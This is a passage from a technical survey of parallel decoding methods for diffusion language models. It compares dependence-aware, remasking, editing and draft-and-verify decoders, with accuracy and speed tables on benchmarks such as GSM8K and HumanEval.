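| GSM8K | 76.8 (73) | 68.5 (110) | 71.7 (49) |
| MATH-500 | 28.0 (96) | 27.8 (133) | 29.0 (59) |
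| HumanEval | 37.2 (92) | 37.2 (108) | 36.6 (45) |
| MBPP | 20.6 (42) | 40.4 (153) | 40.4 (38) |
| IFEval | 58.3 (100) | 64.7 (178) | 62.0 (50) |

DAPD's main benefit is speed. On MBPP, the threshold without blocks is as accurate as DAPD, and both are almost twice as accurate as the threshold with blocks. On HumanEval, DAPD generated 106 tokens per second, compared with 51 for the threshold with blocks, so building the graph adds little time. On prompts with five unrelated trivia questions, DAPD could work on all the answers at once and needed 66 steps instead of 124. Both methods answered about 52% of the questions correctly.

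On ParallelBench, DAPD raised the score for writing sentences from given words from 78.2 to 88.2, with fewer steps. But on the list tasks with 15 names, it lowered the score from 55.9 to 55.3 and took nearly twice as many steps. These tasks include shuffling, where dependence between tokens is most harmful.

Attention is an imperfect measure of dependence. A large weight shows that information flows between two positions, but that information may not change the prediction. While both positions are masked, the weight also can't reflect which tokens will fill them. One position can influence another through intermediate positions, which the direct weight between the two misses, and some tokens attract attention almost regardless of their content. *DAWN* (2026), another decoder based on attention, keeps only the strongest links in its graph and lets positions strongly linked to reliable tokens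 be decoded at lower confidence. *DOS* (2026) uses attention to find the positions best supported by the text already written.

### Training a predictor of influence

A small trained network can estimate influence without relying on raw attention. Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, define the influence of position $j$ on position $i$ as

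$$D_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x_j}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(p(x_i\mid c),\; p(x_i\mid c, x_j)\big)\Big],$$

the average total variation distance between the predictions at $i$ before and after $x_j$ appears, given the visible text $c$. For "New York" and "Los Angeles", revealing the first word turns an even choice into a certainty, so $D_{ij} = 0.5$. This measure also captures indirect influence, such as that of the city on the amount while the currency is still blank.

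Ringel and colleagues' decoder, DEMASK, adds a predictor with 26 million parameters to Dream, which has 7 billion. The predictor uses Dream's last hidden states to estimate the influence between all pairs of masked positions. To create the training data, they revealed tokens one at a time in about 500,000 partly masked responses, which took 3.5 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Training the predictor took another 95 minutes.

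At each step, DEMASK selects the leftmost mask, then considers positions with a confidence above 0.9. It repeatedly adds the position that the selected positions influence least, and stops before the sum of these influences exceeds 0.04.

Ringel and colleagues prove that, if the influences are exact, this sum limits the total variation distance between parallel sampling and the model's joint distribution. The proof switches the selected tokens one at a time from joint to separate draws. Each switch changes the distribution by at most the combined influence of the earlier tokens on that token. The proof assumes that this combined influence is no larger than the sum of their individual influences (sub-additivity). The limit applies to one step, and the limits add up across steps. After 25 steps at 0.04 each, the total can reach 1, which is the maximum possible distance and therefore guarantees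 nothing.

The table gives accuracy (%) on Dream, with the speed-up over decoding one token per step in brackets. The first two methods choose the positions with the lowest entropy.

| Benchmark | One token per step | Two tokens per step | KLASS | DEMASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 43.9 | 39.7 (2.0×) | 45.7 (1.3×) | 47.5 (1.7×) |
| GSM8K | 81.2 | 76.7 (2.2×) | 82.0 (1.1×) | 82.8 (1.8×) |
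| HumanEval | 53.7 | 31.1 (1.1×) | 55.5 (1.1×) | 54.9 (1.7×) |
| MBPP | 58.0 | 43.8 (1.3×) | 58.2 (1.6×) | 57.6 (2.2×) |

DEMASK was faster than KLASS at similar accuracy. Part of its gain on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, may come from always including the leftmost mask, since writing one token at a time from left to right scored 45.7%. The comparison doesn't include decoding with only a 0.9 confidence threshold, so it doesn't show how much the predictor adds to DEMASK's own confidence filter.

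### Scoring pairs by similarity

In *Mean-Field Parallel Decoding for Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, Zoabi, Ringel and colleagues (2026) compare the marginals directly instead of using attention or training. They reason that neighbouring masks with similar predictions often produce repeated or incompatible words, as in "she drinks drinks". Their decoder gives each pair of masks a similarity $S_{ij}$, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their marginals. The similarity is 0 when the marginals share no tokens and 1 for the most similar pair.

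Each position starts with the log-margin $c_i$, the logarithm of the ratio between its two highest probabilities. The decoder then computes a commit score

$$q_i \leftarrow \sigma\Big(c_i-\sum_{j\neq i} S_{ij}\,q_j\Big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It starts from $q_i = \sigma(c_i)$, updates all the scores twice and commits every position above a threshold, such as 0.85. Positions with similar predictions thus lower each other's scores. The name comes from mean-field approximation, a method from physics that replaces the interactions between many variables with their average effects.

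Similarity is a poor guide to dependence. If the candidates are "New" and "Los" at one position and "York" and "Angeles" at the next, the two distributions don't overlap, so the rule applies no penalty even though the words depend on each other. But if the answers to two unrelated yes-or-no questions each have "yes" at 0.9 and "no" at 0.1, their similarity is 1. The updates lower both scores from 0.90 to 0.80, so the decoder delays two answers that it could safely write together. The rule also uses only marginals, so Webb and colleagues' theorem applies to it.

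Across three models and four benchmarks, mean-field decoding was on average 5.1 times as fast as decoding by entropy. Most of this speed apparently did not come from the similarity scores. In a test with Dream on GSM8K, removing them cut the number of passes from 54 to 49 and accuracy from 73.2% to 72.4%. Zoabi and colleagues acknowledge that their score is only a proxy and doesn't capture dependence among larger groups of tokens.

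### Replacing similarity with measured influence

Oved and Wolf (2026), in *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, published in November, keep the mean-field update but replace $S_{ij}$ with

$$\Delta_{ij} = c_i - c_i^{(j)},$$

where $c_i^{(j)}$ is the log-margin of the same token at $i$ after the decoder provisionally writes the most likely token at $j$. A positive value means that the two tokens conflict, and a negative value means that one supports the other.

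The sign lets the decoder write dependent tokens together if they fit. Suppose the network gives "New" and "York" a probability of 0.6 each and "Los" and "Angeles" 0.4 each, and either word of a name raises the other's probability to 0.99. Each log-margin is then 0.41, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is −4.19. Two updates raise both scores from 0.60 to 0.99, so the decoder writes "New York" in one step. "Harry" rules out "Wars", so the decoder doesn't write "Harry Wars" in one step. This works for greedy decoding, which Oved and Wolf used throughout. A sampler that drew the words at random could still write "New Angeles".

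Measuring dependence exactly would take about nine forward passes per step. To reduce this, the decoder tests only the most confident candidates, 12 on LLaDA and 20 on Dream. It recomputes only the masked positions in the current block, within the main pass. It has to use candidates from the previous step and discards a test if the candidate has changed, so it measures only about half of the pairs. Its measurements have a correlation of 0.96 to 0.97 with exact ones, and a step takes 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as a mean-field step.

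The table gives accuracy (%) on LLaDA, with seconds per answer in brackets.

| Benchmark | One token per step | Threshold 0.9 | Mean-field | Measured coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.9 (32.4) | 78.2 (10.0) | 76.6 (8.1) | 76.3 (5.9) |
| MATH | 33.8 (26.2) | 33.4 (10.3) | 32.0 (8.2) | 31.2 (6.1) |
| HumanEval | 41.5 (12.3) | 42.7 (3.8) | 37.2 (2.9) | 39.0 (2.8) |
| MBPP | 30.0 (26.9) | 30.2 (7.4) | 30.2 (5.3) | 29.0 (4.0) |

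Across LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, measured coupling needed 26% to 55% fewer steps than mean-field decoding, and its accuracy was 1.1 points lower on average. The largest drop was 6.1 points, for Dream on HumanEval, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so this could be due to chance.

The method took fewer steps because it used measurements of which tokens support each other. When Oved and Wolf kept only the conflicts, the number of steps rose from 40 to 72, and accuracy on GSM8K went from 76.3% to 78.2%. Shuffling the measured values among token pairs instead lowered accuracy to 40.1%. At the same threshold, confidence alone reached 78.1% on GSM8K in 52 steps, similarity 76.6% in 65, and measured influence 76.4% in 37. On MBPP, however, similarity raised accuracy from 26.8% to 30.2%.

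Oved and Wolf also checked coherence more directly. They masked each committed token again, while keeping the other tokens from the same step visible, and checked whether the model still preferred it. On GSM8K, the model changed its choice for 0.8% of tokens when measured coupling was used to select them, and for 2.9% when a confidence threshold was used with about as many steps. Tokens can pass this check and still be wrong, because they may support each other's errors.

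A key-value cache removes most of the speed advantage. With caching, measured coupling took 1.96 seconds per GSM8K answer, compared with 2.06 for mean-field decoding and 2.31 for the 0.9 threshold. Its accuracy was 75.4%, compared with 79.4% for the threshold.

### When every pair looks safe

Tokens that look independent in pairs can still depend on each other as a group, as the commands in ScanAndAdd do. An example is two random digits from 0 to 2 and their sum modulo 3. Knowing one of the three does not help predict either of the others, but any two determine the third. DEMASK's influence scores are therefore zero for every pair, although drawing the three tokens separately gives the right sum only a third of the time. Sub-additivity fails completely here, because two known tokens together shift the prediction for the third by a total variation distance of 2/3, while each alone shifts it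 by zero. DEMASK's confidence filter would still prevent the error, because each token has a confidence of only one third.

PUNT can detect this dependence because it tests against groups of tokens, but only if two of the three tokens are filled in when it tests the third. If the three tokens rank second, third and fourth among four masked positions, no round meets this condition and PUNT accepts all three. Attention has an advantage here, since DAPD's attention scores identified these triples in its synthetic test.

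Such cases seem uncommon in ordinary text, though the evidence is limited. Ringel and colleagues tested groups of up to six random positions and found that sub-additivity failed in less than 6% of cases. But random positions are often far apart, and a decoder may write neighbouring words together. Oved and Wolf's method also adds up individual influences. When it committed eight or more tokens on GSM8K, the sum led to the wrong decision for 15.6% of the positions still masked. For committed tokens, the sum and an exact measurement agreed 96% of the time.

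DAPD has a different weakness, which the six blanks illustrate. It keeps two positions out of the same step only if they share an edge, but tokens can also depend on each other indirectly, through another blank. Kim and colleagues recognize this but argue that purely indirect dependence is negligible in natural language, and that separating those positions too would allow too few tokens per step.

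*Walk fast but be careful* (Bansal, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where indirect dependence does matter. The paper trains diffusion models on random walks, in which each step moves along an edge of a hidden network. Alternate positions in a walk don't depend on each other directly, but writing them all at once can leave a gap that no single stop can fill. The paper's "bisection" sampler writes the middle position first, then the middle of each half, and so on. If the marginals are exact, this method introduces no errors, and it writes a walk of 255 positions in eight passes.

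In the trained models, the total correlation between tokens written together was about ten times as large as the error in the marginals. Bansal and colleagues also proved that filling the two lowest-entropy positions at each step works better than random choice on some networks and worse on others. Bisection also gave good trade-offs between speed and quality on ordinary text, mathematics and code, even though language lacks the simple structure of a random walk.

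### Whether testing can pay for itself

Tests for dependence save computation only if they use less computation than the steps they remove. *Counterfactual Probing for Parallel Unmasking with Hidden Forest Structure* (2026) proves that the total number of forward passes, tests included, can grow more slowly than the text length $N$ if the dependence graph has no loops and the text meets several other conditions. The total then grows roughly as $N^{0.67}$ to $N^{0.78}$, depending on how quickly token frequencies fall from common to rare tokens. The method achieves this by changing many tokens in the same pass and measuring the effects on many others, so one pass tests many pairs. PUNT and similar methods have no such guarantee.

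The paper also proves that for any sampler that draws tokens separately and never revises them, either the number of tests or the number of writing steps must grow as some power of $N$. Both results apply when the sampler doesn't know the text's graph in advance. The positive result requires accurate predictions for every partly masked text, including the artificial ones that the tests create, but ordinary training makes predictions accurate only on average.

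## Planning which positions to write and rewrite

A decoder that can rewrite its output doesn't have to prevent every clash between tokens written in the same step, because it can later replace the ones that don't fit. The hard part is finding the errors. Some methods use a planner to decide which positions to write or rewrite next, while the denoiser predicts the tokens. Other methods use the model's own probabilities to choose which tokens to rewrite, or remask tokens at random.

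To compare them, suppose a decoder has just written "She flew to New Angeles" in one step, and the data contain only New York and Los Angeles, equally often. Changing just one word of the name can repair it, but changing both at once can produce "Los York".

### A planner and a denoiser

Liu, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *Think While You Generate*, introduced this division of labour as DDPD, short for Discrete Diffusion with Planned Denoising. It builds on uniform-state diffusion, in which the model has to work out which tokens are noise as well as what belongs in their place. The rate at which position $i$ changes to token $v$ is a product of three factors:

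$$\frac{\dot\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\;\cdot\; p(z^i = N \mid x_t)\;\cdot\; p(x_0^i = v \mid x_t,\, z^i = N).$$

The first factor depends only on the schedule, where $\alpha_t$ is the share of the original text that should be in place at time $t$. The planner estimates the second factor, the probability that position $i$ holds noise, written $z^i = N$. The denoiser provides the third, the probability of each replacement token. Masked diffusion fixes the second factor at 1 for masks and 0 for written tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that this is the best choice only if the denoiser never makes a mistake.

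DDPD generates text as follows:

1. Run the planner to get the probability of noise at every position.
2. Draw one position, favouring those with a high probability.
3. Run the denoiser and draw a new token for that position.
4. Repeat until the planner finds almost no noise or the budget of steps runs out.

The planner learns from texts in which random tokens have replaced some of the originals. "New Angeles" is most likely a real name with one word replaced, and either word could be the replacement, so an exact planner gives each a noise probability of about one half. If DDPD picks the second position, the denoiser treats "New" as correct and writes "York", and if it picks the first, the denoiser keeps "Angeles" and writes "Los". Both names come out equally often, as in the data.

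The sum of the planner's probabilities also estimates how many tokens are still wrong. If the schedule ends while, for example, a tenth of the tokens are still wrong by this estimate, DDPD continues denoising.

This version of DDPD runs two networks at each step and changes only one token, so it improves quality rather than speed. To account for the extra computation, Liu and colleagues also tested baselines with twice the parameters or twice the steps. On 256-letter Wikipedia passages from text8, DDPD balanced quality and diversity better than a masked model twice the size. Weakening the planner hurt results more than weakening the denoiser. On 1,024-token web texts, generative perplexity kept improving as the number of steps rose from 1,024 to 4,096, but incoherent text can also score well on that measure.

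The parallel version was tested on images made of 128 tokens. With 16 steps and the same denoiser, planning improved FID, an image-quality score where lower is better, from 32.4 to 5.1. However, lowering the sampling temperature to 0.6 brought the baseline's FID to 4.9 without a planner.

### Path planning

Peng, Bezemek and colleagues (2025), in *Path Planning for Diffusion Language Model Sampling*, brought planning to masked diffusion with a method called P2. Each step works as follows:

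1. The denoiser proposes a token for every position.
2. The planner scores all positions, including those that already hold tokens.
3. The decoder selects the $k$ positions with the highest scores. Masks among them receive their proposed tokens, and written tokens among them stay.
4. All other positions become masks or remain so.

At each step, P2 selects the $k$ positions with the best scores, and $k$ grows until it covers the whole text. A written token can lose its place to a masked position with a better score, and it is then masked again. A setting called $\eta$ multiplies the scores of masked positions, so raising it causes more remasking. In the last step P2 selects every position, so it cannot repair a clash that it introduces in that step.

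Peng and colleagues tried three planners. The first, self-planning, reuses the denoiser's probabilities and needs no extra network. The second scores written tokens with BERT, whose training includes some randomly replaced words. The third is a BERT model fine-tuned to predict whether the denoiser's proposals match the real text. Peng and colleagues prove that the ideal planner of this third kind scores a written token by its probability given all the other visible tokens, so both words of "New Angeles" would score zero.

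Self-planning can miss a wrong token because it scores a written position by the probability of the token that the denoiser would now propose there, even if a different token occupies it (Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues, 2026, *ReMaRL*). If the second word is "Angeles" but the denoiser now gives "York" a high probability, that probability raises the position's score and helps to keep "Angeles". Shibaev and colleagues instead score the token that is actually there, and add some randomness to the choice of positions. In tests with 16 forward passes, this simple rule came second only to their own trained planner on all four benchmarks.

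Peng and colleagues tested P2 with self-planning on DiffuLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion model. Its HumanEval score rose from 13.2% to 17.6%, and its ROUGE-1 score for filling gaps in stories rose from 20.3 to 25.4. They searched for the best $\eta$ on each task, which favours P2 somewhat.

A separate comparison shows how much of the gain came from rewriting.

| Decoding rule | HumanEval (%) | Story filling (ROUGE-1) |
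|---|---|---|
| Random order, no rewriting | 12.1 | 17.2 |
| Most confident first, no rewriting | 16.1 | 24.7 |
| P2 with self-planning | 18.0 | 25.3 |

Choosing positions by confidence accounts for about two thirds of the improvement on HumanEval and more than nine tenths on stories. The remaining 1.9 points on HumanEval equal about three of its 164 problems.

An external planner also slows generation. In a test on protein sequences, adding an 8-million-parameter planner to a 150-million-parameter denoiser reduced the speed from 673 to 510 tokens per second.

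### Training for the order of generation

Masked diffusion models train on random mask patterns, but a planner makes some patterns far more common than others during decoding. For example, if a decoder always fills in first names before surnames, the network rarely has to predict a first name from a surname, even though it spends part of its training on that task.

In *Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training*, Peng, Bezemek and colleagues (2025) show that this mismatch also undermines the usual justification for the training loss. The loss gives a lower bound on the log-probability of a text when the model writes tokens in random order. They prove that when the model writes the token it is most confident about first, the log-probability can fall below this bound. Their counterexample uses an imperfect network, which gives the same text different probabilities depending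 on the order in which its tokens are written.

PAPL is a training method simplified from a new bound that includes the planner. It gives more weight to the loss at masked positions where the model is confident, since a planner would probably fill those next. The change takes one line of code. PAPL raised HumanEval accuracy from 18.5% to 20.8% with one attempt per problem, and from 31.1% to 38.4% with ten. On free text, it improved MAUVE by a factor of up to four.

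The analysis assumes that the planner fills one position per step, so it addresses inaccurate marginals but not the dependence between tokens written in the same step. A network trained this way would still give "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each.

### Remasking at random

A decoder can also repair text without first locating the errors. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, introduced ReMDM, which turns each written token back into a mask with probability $\sigma_t$ at every step. To stay on schedule, it fills each masked position with probability

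$$\frac{\alpha_s-(1-\sigma_t)\,\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t},$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_s$ are the shares of tokens that should be in place before and after the step. Suppose a text of 100 tokens is due to go from 50 written tokens to 60. Ordinary masked diffusion writes 10 tokens. With $\sigma_t = 0.04$, ReMDM removes 2 on average and writes 12. The share of masks at each stage matches what the model met in training, so ReMDM works on existing models. But at a fixed number of steps, it also writes more tokens together.

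With $\sigma_t = 0.04$, each step has about an 8% chance of masking at least one word of "New Angeles". If only one is masked, the model replaces it with a word that fits the other, which repairs the name. A correct "New York" is just as likely to lose a word, but the model then restores the same word. Repeated remasking therefore repairs broken names and leaves correct ones intact, though a mismatch written in the last few steps will probably remain.

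One version of ReMDM remasks tokens more often if their probability was low when the model wrote them. However, it is no more likely to remask "New Angeles" than "New York", because each word in both names had a probability of one half when the model wrote it.

Another version, ReMDM-loop, first writes most of the text normally, then remasks and rewrites some tokens while keeping the number of written tokens constant, and finally fills the remaining gaps. Wang and colleagues used it for runs with at least 1,024 steps and plain ReMDM for shorter ones. The table gives MAUVE scores (higher is better) for texts of 1,024 tokens. The forward–backward corrector is an earlier remasking method that ReMDM includes as a special case.

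| Steps | Masked diffusion | Forward–backward corrector | ReMDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.015 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| 256 | 0.023 | 0.084 | 0.216 |
| 512 | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.350 |
| 1,024 | 0.042 | 0.133 | 0.403 |
| 4,096 | 0.035 | 0.243 | 0.656 |

An AR model of the same design scored 0.760. ReMDM came close only with four times as many steps as tokens. With that many steps, most tokens are written alone, so few can conflict with others written in the same step, and much of the gain must come from correcting the model's ordinary mistakes. At 128 steps, or eight tokens per step, all the diffusion methods scored below 0.07.

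ReMDM's gains on LLaDA were small. With answers of up to 32 tokens, it raised LLaDA's score on Countdown, a number puzzle, from 45.2% to 46.1%.

### Broad drafts and strict checks

*Wide-In, Narrow-Out* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder, WINO, that uses the visible text to decide which tokens to remask. In each step, WINO writes every token in the current block whose confidence exceeds a drafting threshold between 0.5 and 0.7, and remasks tokens already in the block whose probability is below 0.9. Both operations use the same forward pass. Plan-verify-fill, by contrast, checks tokens before committing them.

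A check of this kind has to hide each token from the network while testing it, because the network tends to give a token a high probability when that token is in its input. WINO therefore appends a "shadow block" made up entirely of masks, one for each token in the real block. Each mask has the same position number as its token and can attend to all the text except that token. Judging by the reported speeds, the extra masks make each step 7% to 9% slower.

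Uniform-state models face the same problem, and its size can be calculated. Gourevitch, Janati and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Diffusion Models Revisited*, distinguish the usual prediction for a position from the "leave-one-out" prediction, which ignores the token currently there. To get from the second to the first, one multiplies the current token's probability by

$$1+\frac{K\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}$$

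and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where $K$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and $\alpha_t = 0.9$, the factor is about 450,000. A token to which the rest of the text gives a probability of only 0.1% then gets 99.8% in the usual prediction. That is correct if errors are random tokens, which would rarely fit even this well. But the words in "New Angeles" are plausible individually, so the usual prediction can overestimate how reliable they are. Gourevitch and colleagues found that building models around the leave-one-out prediction consistently improved the text they generated.

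The table shows Hong and colleagues' results for LLaDA when it generated 256-token responses in two blocks. The baseline wrote one token per step, so it always took 256 steps.

| Benchmark | One token per step (%) | WINO (%) | WINO's steps | Speed-up in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.2 | 75.8 | 42 | 5.7× |
| MATH-500 | 32.0 | 34.2 | 74 | 3.2× |
| HumanEval | 37.8 | 42.1 | 93 | 2.6× |
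| MBPP | 36.4 | 36.4 | 97 | 2.5× |
| Countdown | 24.2 | 33.2 | 106 | 2.3× |
| Sudoku | 14.2 | 15.2 | 132 | 1.8× |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 59.1 | 81.2 | 40 | 5.9× |

WINO matched or beat the baseline on every task. Repairing clashes between parallel tokens cannot explain the higher scores, because the baseline has no factorization error. WINO may have corrected tokens that the baseline committed too early. But the 22-point gain on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test, seems more likely to come from a problem with the baseline's settings or answer format. The table doesn't show how much WINO improves on a simple confidence threshold. In other tests on GSM8K, LLaDA with the 0.9 threshold reached similar accuracy in 73 to 77 steps, though with smaller blocks.

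Zeng, Hong and colleagues (2026) used WINO's corrections as training data in *Roll Out and Roll Back*, the successor to WINO. They ran WINO on training problems and recorded the step at which each token took its final form. If WINO kept removing a token until late in the process, the model had probably tried to write it too early. They then trained the model to write tokens in the recorded order, keeping later tokens masked until their turn.

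The resulting system, WINO+, is meant to match training to generation, as PAPL is, but it learns an order that has already passed a check. On GSM8K, it scored 76.6% and needed 6.8 times fewer steps than the baseline, compared with 75.8% and 6.1 times fewer for WINO. The step reduction improved more on Flickr30K, an image-captioning benchmark, from 10.1 times with WINO to 16.2 times with WINO+.

### Unreliable words in the check

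WINO takes the most likely word at each position, so it would write "New Angeles" only if the network's marginals were wrong. Suppose the network gives "New" a probability of 0.60 and "Angeles" 0.55, so both pass a drafting threshold of 0.5. In the next step, WINO checks each word with the other visible. Both probabilities are now close to zero, so WINO removes both words, although removing one would have been enough. If nothing else in the block has changed, the next draft can contain the same pair.

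Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Revocable Decoding for Efficient Diffusion Large Language Model Inference*, identified this problem with the example "Los Diego". They use "revocable decoding" for any method that can take back written tokens. Their method, DARD, adds a "candidate" state between masked and accepted for tokens with middling confidence. It checks each candidate using only the accepted tokens and any candidates with higher confidence, and it checks accepted tokens without using the candidates.

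In the example, DARD checks "New" without "Angeles" visible, so the probability of "New" stays at 0.60 and it remains a candidate. DARD checks the second position with "New" visible, and the prediction there becomes "York" with near certainty, so it immediately replaces "Angeles". This resembles writing the candidates one at a time, starting with the most confident, but takes one forward pass.

Bad candidates can also worsen the predictions at masked positions. To limit this, DARD predicts each masked position twice, once with the candidates visible and once with them hidden, and blends the two predictions. It gives more weight to the prediction made with candidates visible if most of the nearby candidates have just passed their checks.

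Park and colleagues tested DARD on 12 text and image benchmarks with three models. On LLaDA, it generally matched or exceeded WINO's accuracy in fewer steps. It also generally outperformed Saber, which remasks tokens whose confidence has dropped. On Flickr30K, DARD was 2.71 times as fast as Saber and scored 4.35 points higher on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions.

DARD still relies on confidence to decide which word should guide the other. If an earlier sentence implied Los Angeles but the network failed to account for it and assigned higher confidence to "New", DARD would produce "New York", which is a coherent name but doesn't fit the context.

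### Editing a finished draft

Remasking leaves the number of positions unchanged, so replacing "Los Angeles" with "Paris" leaves a gap, and adding a missing word means moving everything after it. *Edit-Based Refinement for Parallel Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces ME-DLM, a system that can insert and delete tokens. ME-DLM first writes a complete draft in a few highly parallel steps. It then edits the draft in rounds until the model proposes no more changes or reaches the maximum number of rounds.

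For each token, ME-DLM's network makes two predictions. The first is either the token that should be in that position or a deletion symbol. The second is the token that should come next. If the second prediction differs from the first prediction for the following position, ME-DLM inserts the predicted next token between the two positions.

Ren and colleagues build training examples from the model's own drafts. They mask part of a correct text, let the model fill the masked part in parallel, and compute the shortest list of edits that restores the original. The model learns to predict these edits, and later it also trains on drafts it has already edited. It therefore learns from the errors that parallel decoding produces, such as "2 + 2 = 5", which combines parts of three correct sums.

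ME-DLM, which is built on LLaDA, gained 11.6 points on HumanEval and 33.6 on GSM8K with one eighth of the usual number of steps. The GSM8K baseline must also be LLaDA with fewer steps, because LLaDA usually scores above 70% at one token per step, which leaves less than 30 points to gain. The result therefore shows that editing recovers much of the accuracy lost in fast decoding, but not that it improves on slow decoding.

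ME-DLM also predicts its edits in parallel, so they can conflict. If a draft contains "New Angeles", and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely to be correct, then each word is equally likely to be kept or replaced. If the model sampled the two edits independently from these probabilities, it would repair the name half the time, leave it unchanged a quarter of the time and write "Los York" a quarter of the time. Each further round would fix half of the remaining errors. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the edits are predicted separately but argue that the result is still consistent because the model conditions on the full draft and applies the edits together.

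### When the surrounding text is also wrong

All the methods that check a token against its context assume that the context is informative. Webb and colleagues prove that this can fail. Let $x$ be a text that cannot occur in the data, so $p(x) = 0$. For any position $i$,

$$p(x) = p(x_{-i})\;p(x_i \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the rest of the text. At least one factor must be zero, which leaves two cases:

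- The rest of the text is possible, and the token at $i$ has probability zero in it. An accurate network reports the error.
- The rest of the text is itself impossible. The data then define no probability for the token at $i$, so the standard training loss doesn't determine what the network should predict.

"New Angeles" belongs to the first case, even though writing two words together caused the error. Suppose the sentence also names a currency, and that travellers pay in pesos in Buenos Aires and in dollars in New York and Los Angeles. A decoder that writes all three words at once can produce "She flew to New Angeles and paid in pesos".

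| Text | Token checked | Rest of the text | Probability of the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Angeles | New | ▢ Angeles: possible | 0 |
| New Angeles | Angeles | New ▢: possible | 0 |
| New Angeles, pesos | New | ▢ Angeles, pesos: impossible | Undefined |
| New Angeles, pesos | Angeles | New ▢, pesos: impossible | Undefined |
| New Angeles, pesos | pesos | New Angeles, ▢: impossible | Undefined |

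An error is visible at a position if changing only that token could make the text valid. If at least two tokens have to change, the error isn't visible at any single position, whether the token there is wrong or correct.

A single change can fix some joint errors of entangled groups, such as "New Angeles", although Webb and colleagues write that all such errors fall into the second case. Many errors in their own task are also fixable. When a model draws the ten commands of ScanAndAdd separately, 47.0% of the results have one addition too many or too few, which a single change can fix. Only another 22.8% have larger errors, which leave the probability undefined at every position. Even a fixable error can be hard to find. If there are three additions instead of two, the probability is defined only at those three positions, so a decoder that ranks all ten commands by confidence would compare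 three meaningful values with seven arbitrary ones.

The theorem describes what the data determine, not what a network does. By its standard, two garbled names on different pages make every prediction in the text undefined, but a network that has learned which word follows "New" would presumably still detect both. Training can also cover impossible texts. DDPD's planner learns from texts with random errors, although these are usually easier to recognize than "New Angeles", and ME-DLM learns from its own flawed drafts. The practical danger is greatest when several distant parts of a text contain errors that support each other, such as an incorrect figure in a calculation and an answer that follows from it.

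Rewriting also has a limit once the text is valid. To change "New York" to "Los Angeles" one word at a time, a decoder has to pass through an impossible name, such as "New Angeles". If it changes both words at once, it may still produce an impossible name. Webb and colleagues conclude that rewriting cannot restore the correct distribution over valid texts in such cases, which affects variety but not coherence. Their rewriting run that produced only valid texts took 30 steps for 25 tokens, so it was no faster than writing one token per step.

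The most direct evidence that rewriting helps fast decoding comes from Shibaev and colleagues. Their planner, ReMaRL, has roughly 0.3 million parameters and selects which of LLaDA's tokens to write, keep or remask. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. It uses LLaDA's internal states as well as its probabilities, so it is not limited to per-token marginals. With eight forward passes for 256 tokens, ReMaRL solved 50.0% of GSM8K problems and 20.0% of MATH-500 problems. A version trained without the ability to remask solved 38.3% and 15.0%.

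Decoding 32 tokens per step instead of the usual one lowered LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K, and remasking recovered roughly a third of that loss.

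## Drafting, verifying and filling

Remasking repairs text after the decoder has committed it. A decoder can instead treat the tokens it writes in parallel as a draft, test them in the next forward pass and commit only the accepted tokens. The test takes little extra time if the network runs several versions of the text as one batch on a chip with spare capacity. How much coherence this restores depends on what the decoder compares the draft with.

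### Reproducing one-token-per-step decoding

The strictest comparison is with the text that the same model would have written one token at a time. Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Free Draft-and-Verification*, built a decoder called FreeDave on this principle. Each step works as follows:

1. Rank the masked positions by confidence, using the latest predictions.
2. Build several drafts. The first adds the most confident token, the next adds the two most confident, and so on up to a limit of, for example, four.
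3. Run the network on all the drafts in one batch.
4. Accept the one-token draft, which is what one-token-per-step decoding would have written anyway.
5. Accept each longer draft only if its extra token is the one that the network would write next, at the same position, when it reads the draft before it. Stop at the first mismatch.

The batch also yields the predictions for the accepted draft, so the next step can build its drafts without another pass.

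Suppose the most likely tokens for two neighbouring blanks are "New", with probability 0.60, and "Angeles", with probability 0.55. The one-token draft contains "New" and the two-token draft contains "New Angeles". Given "New ▢", the network predicts "York", so the two-token draft fails. FreeDave keeps "New" and writes "York" in the next step.

The guarantee follows by induction. If a draft matches the text that one-token-per-step decoding has reached, the network chooses the same next token from the draft as it would in that decoding. A longer draft that contains this token therefore matches the next state too. The argument applies to greedy decoding, which Wu and Zhang used throughout.

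FreeDave thus prevents all the incoherence that comes from writing dependent tokens together, but it exactly reproduces the mistakes that the model makes at one token per step, including premature answers.

To test the guarantee, Wu and Zhang ran four models in a slow mode with 32-bit precision and no batching. For every model, all 500 answers on MATH-500 and all 164 on HumanEval matched those from one-token-per-step decoding, a total of about 1.17 million tokens. In normal use, rounding errors vary with batch size and occasionally change a token, which moved accuracy by up to 1.6 points in either direction.

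The table shows tokens per forward pass for LLaDA, with the speed-up in tokens per second in brackets. The combined method selects tokens with a 0.95 confidence threshold and uses FreeDave to draft and test additional ones.

| Benchmark | FreeDave | Threshold 0.95 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.50 (2.00×) | 2.61 (2.26×) | 4.39 (3.09×) |
| MATH-500 | 2.45 (2.00×) | 2.61 (2.32×) | 4.40 (3.22×) |
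| HumanEval | 2.45 (2.02×) | 3.33 (2.91×) | 5.48 (3.94×) |
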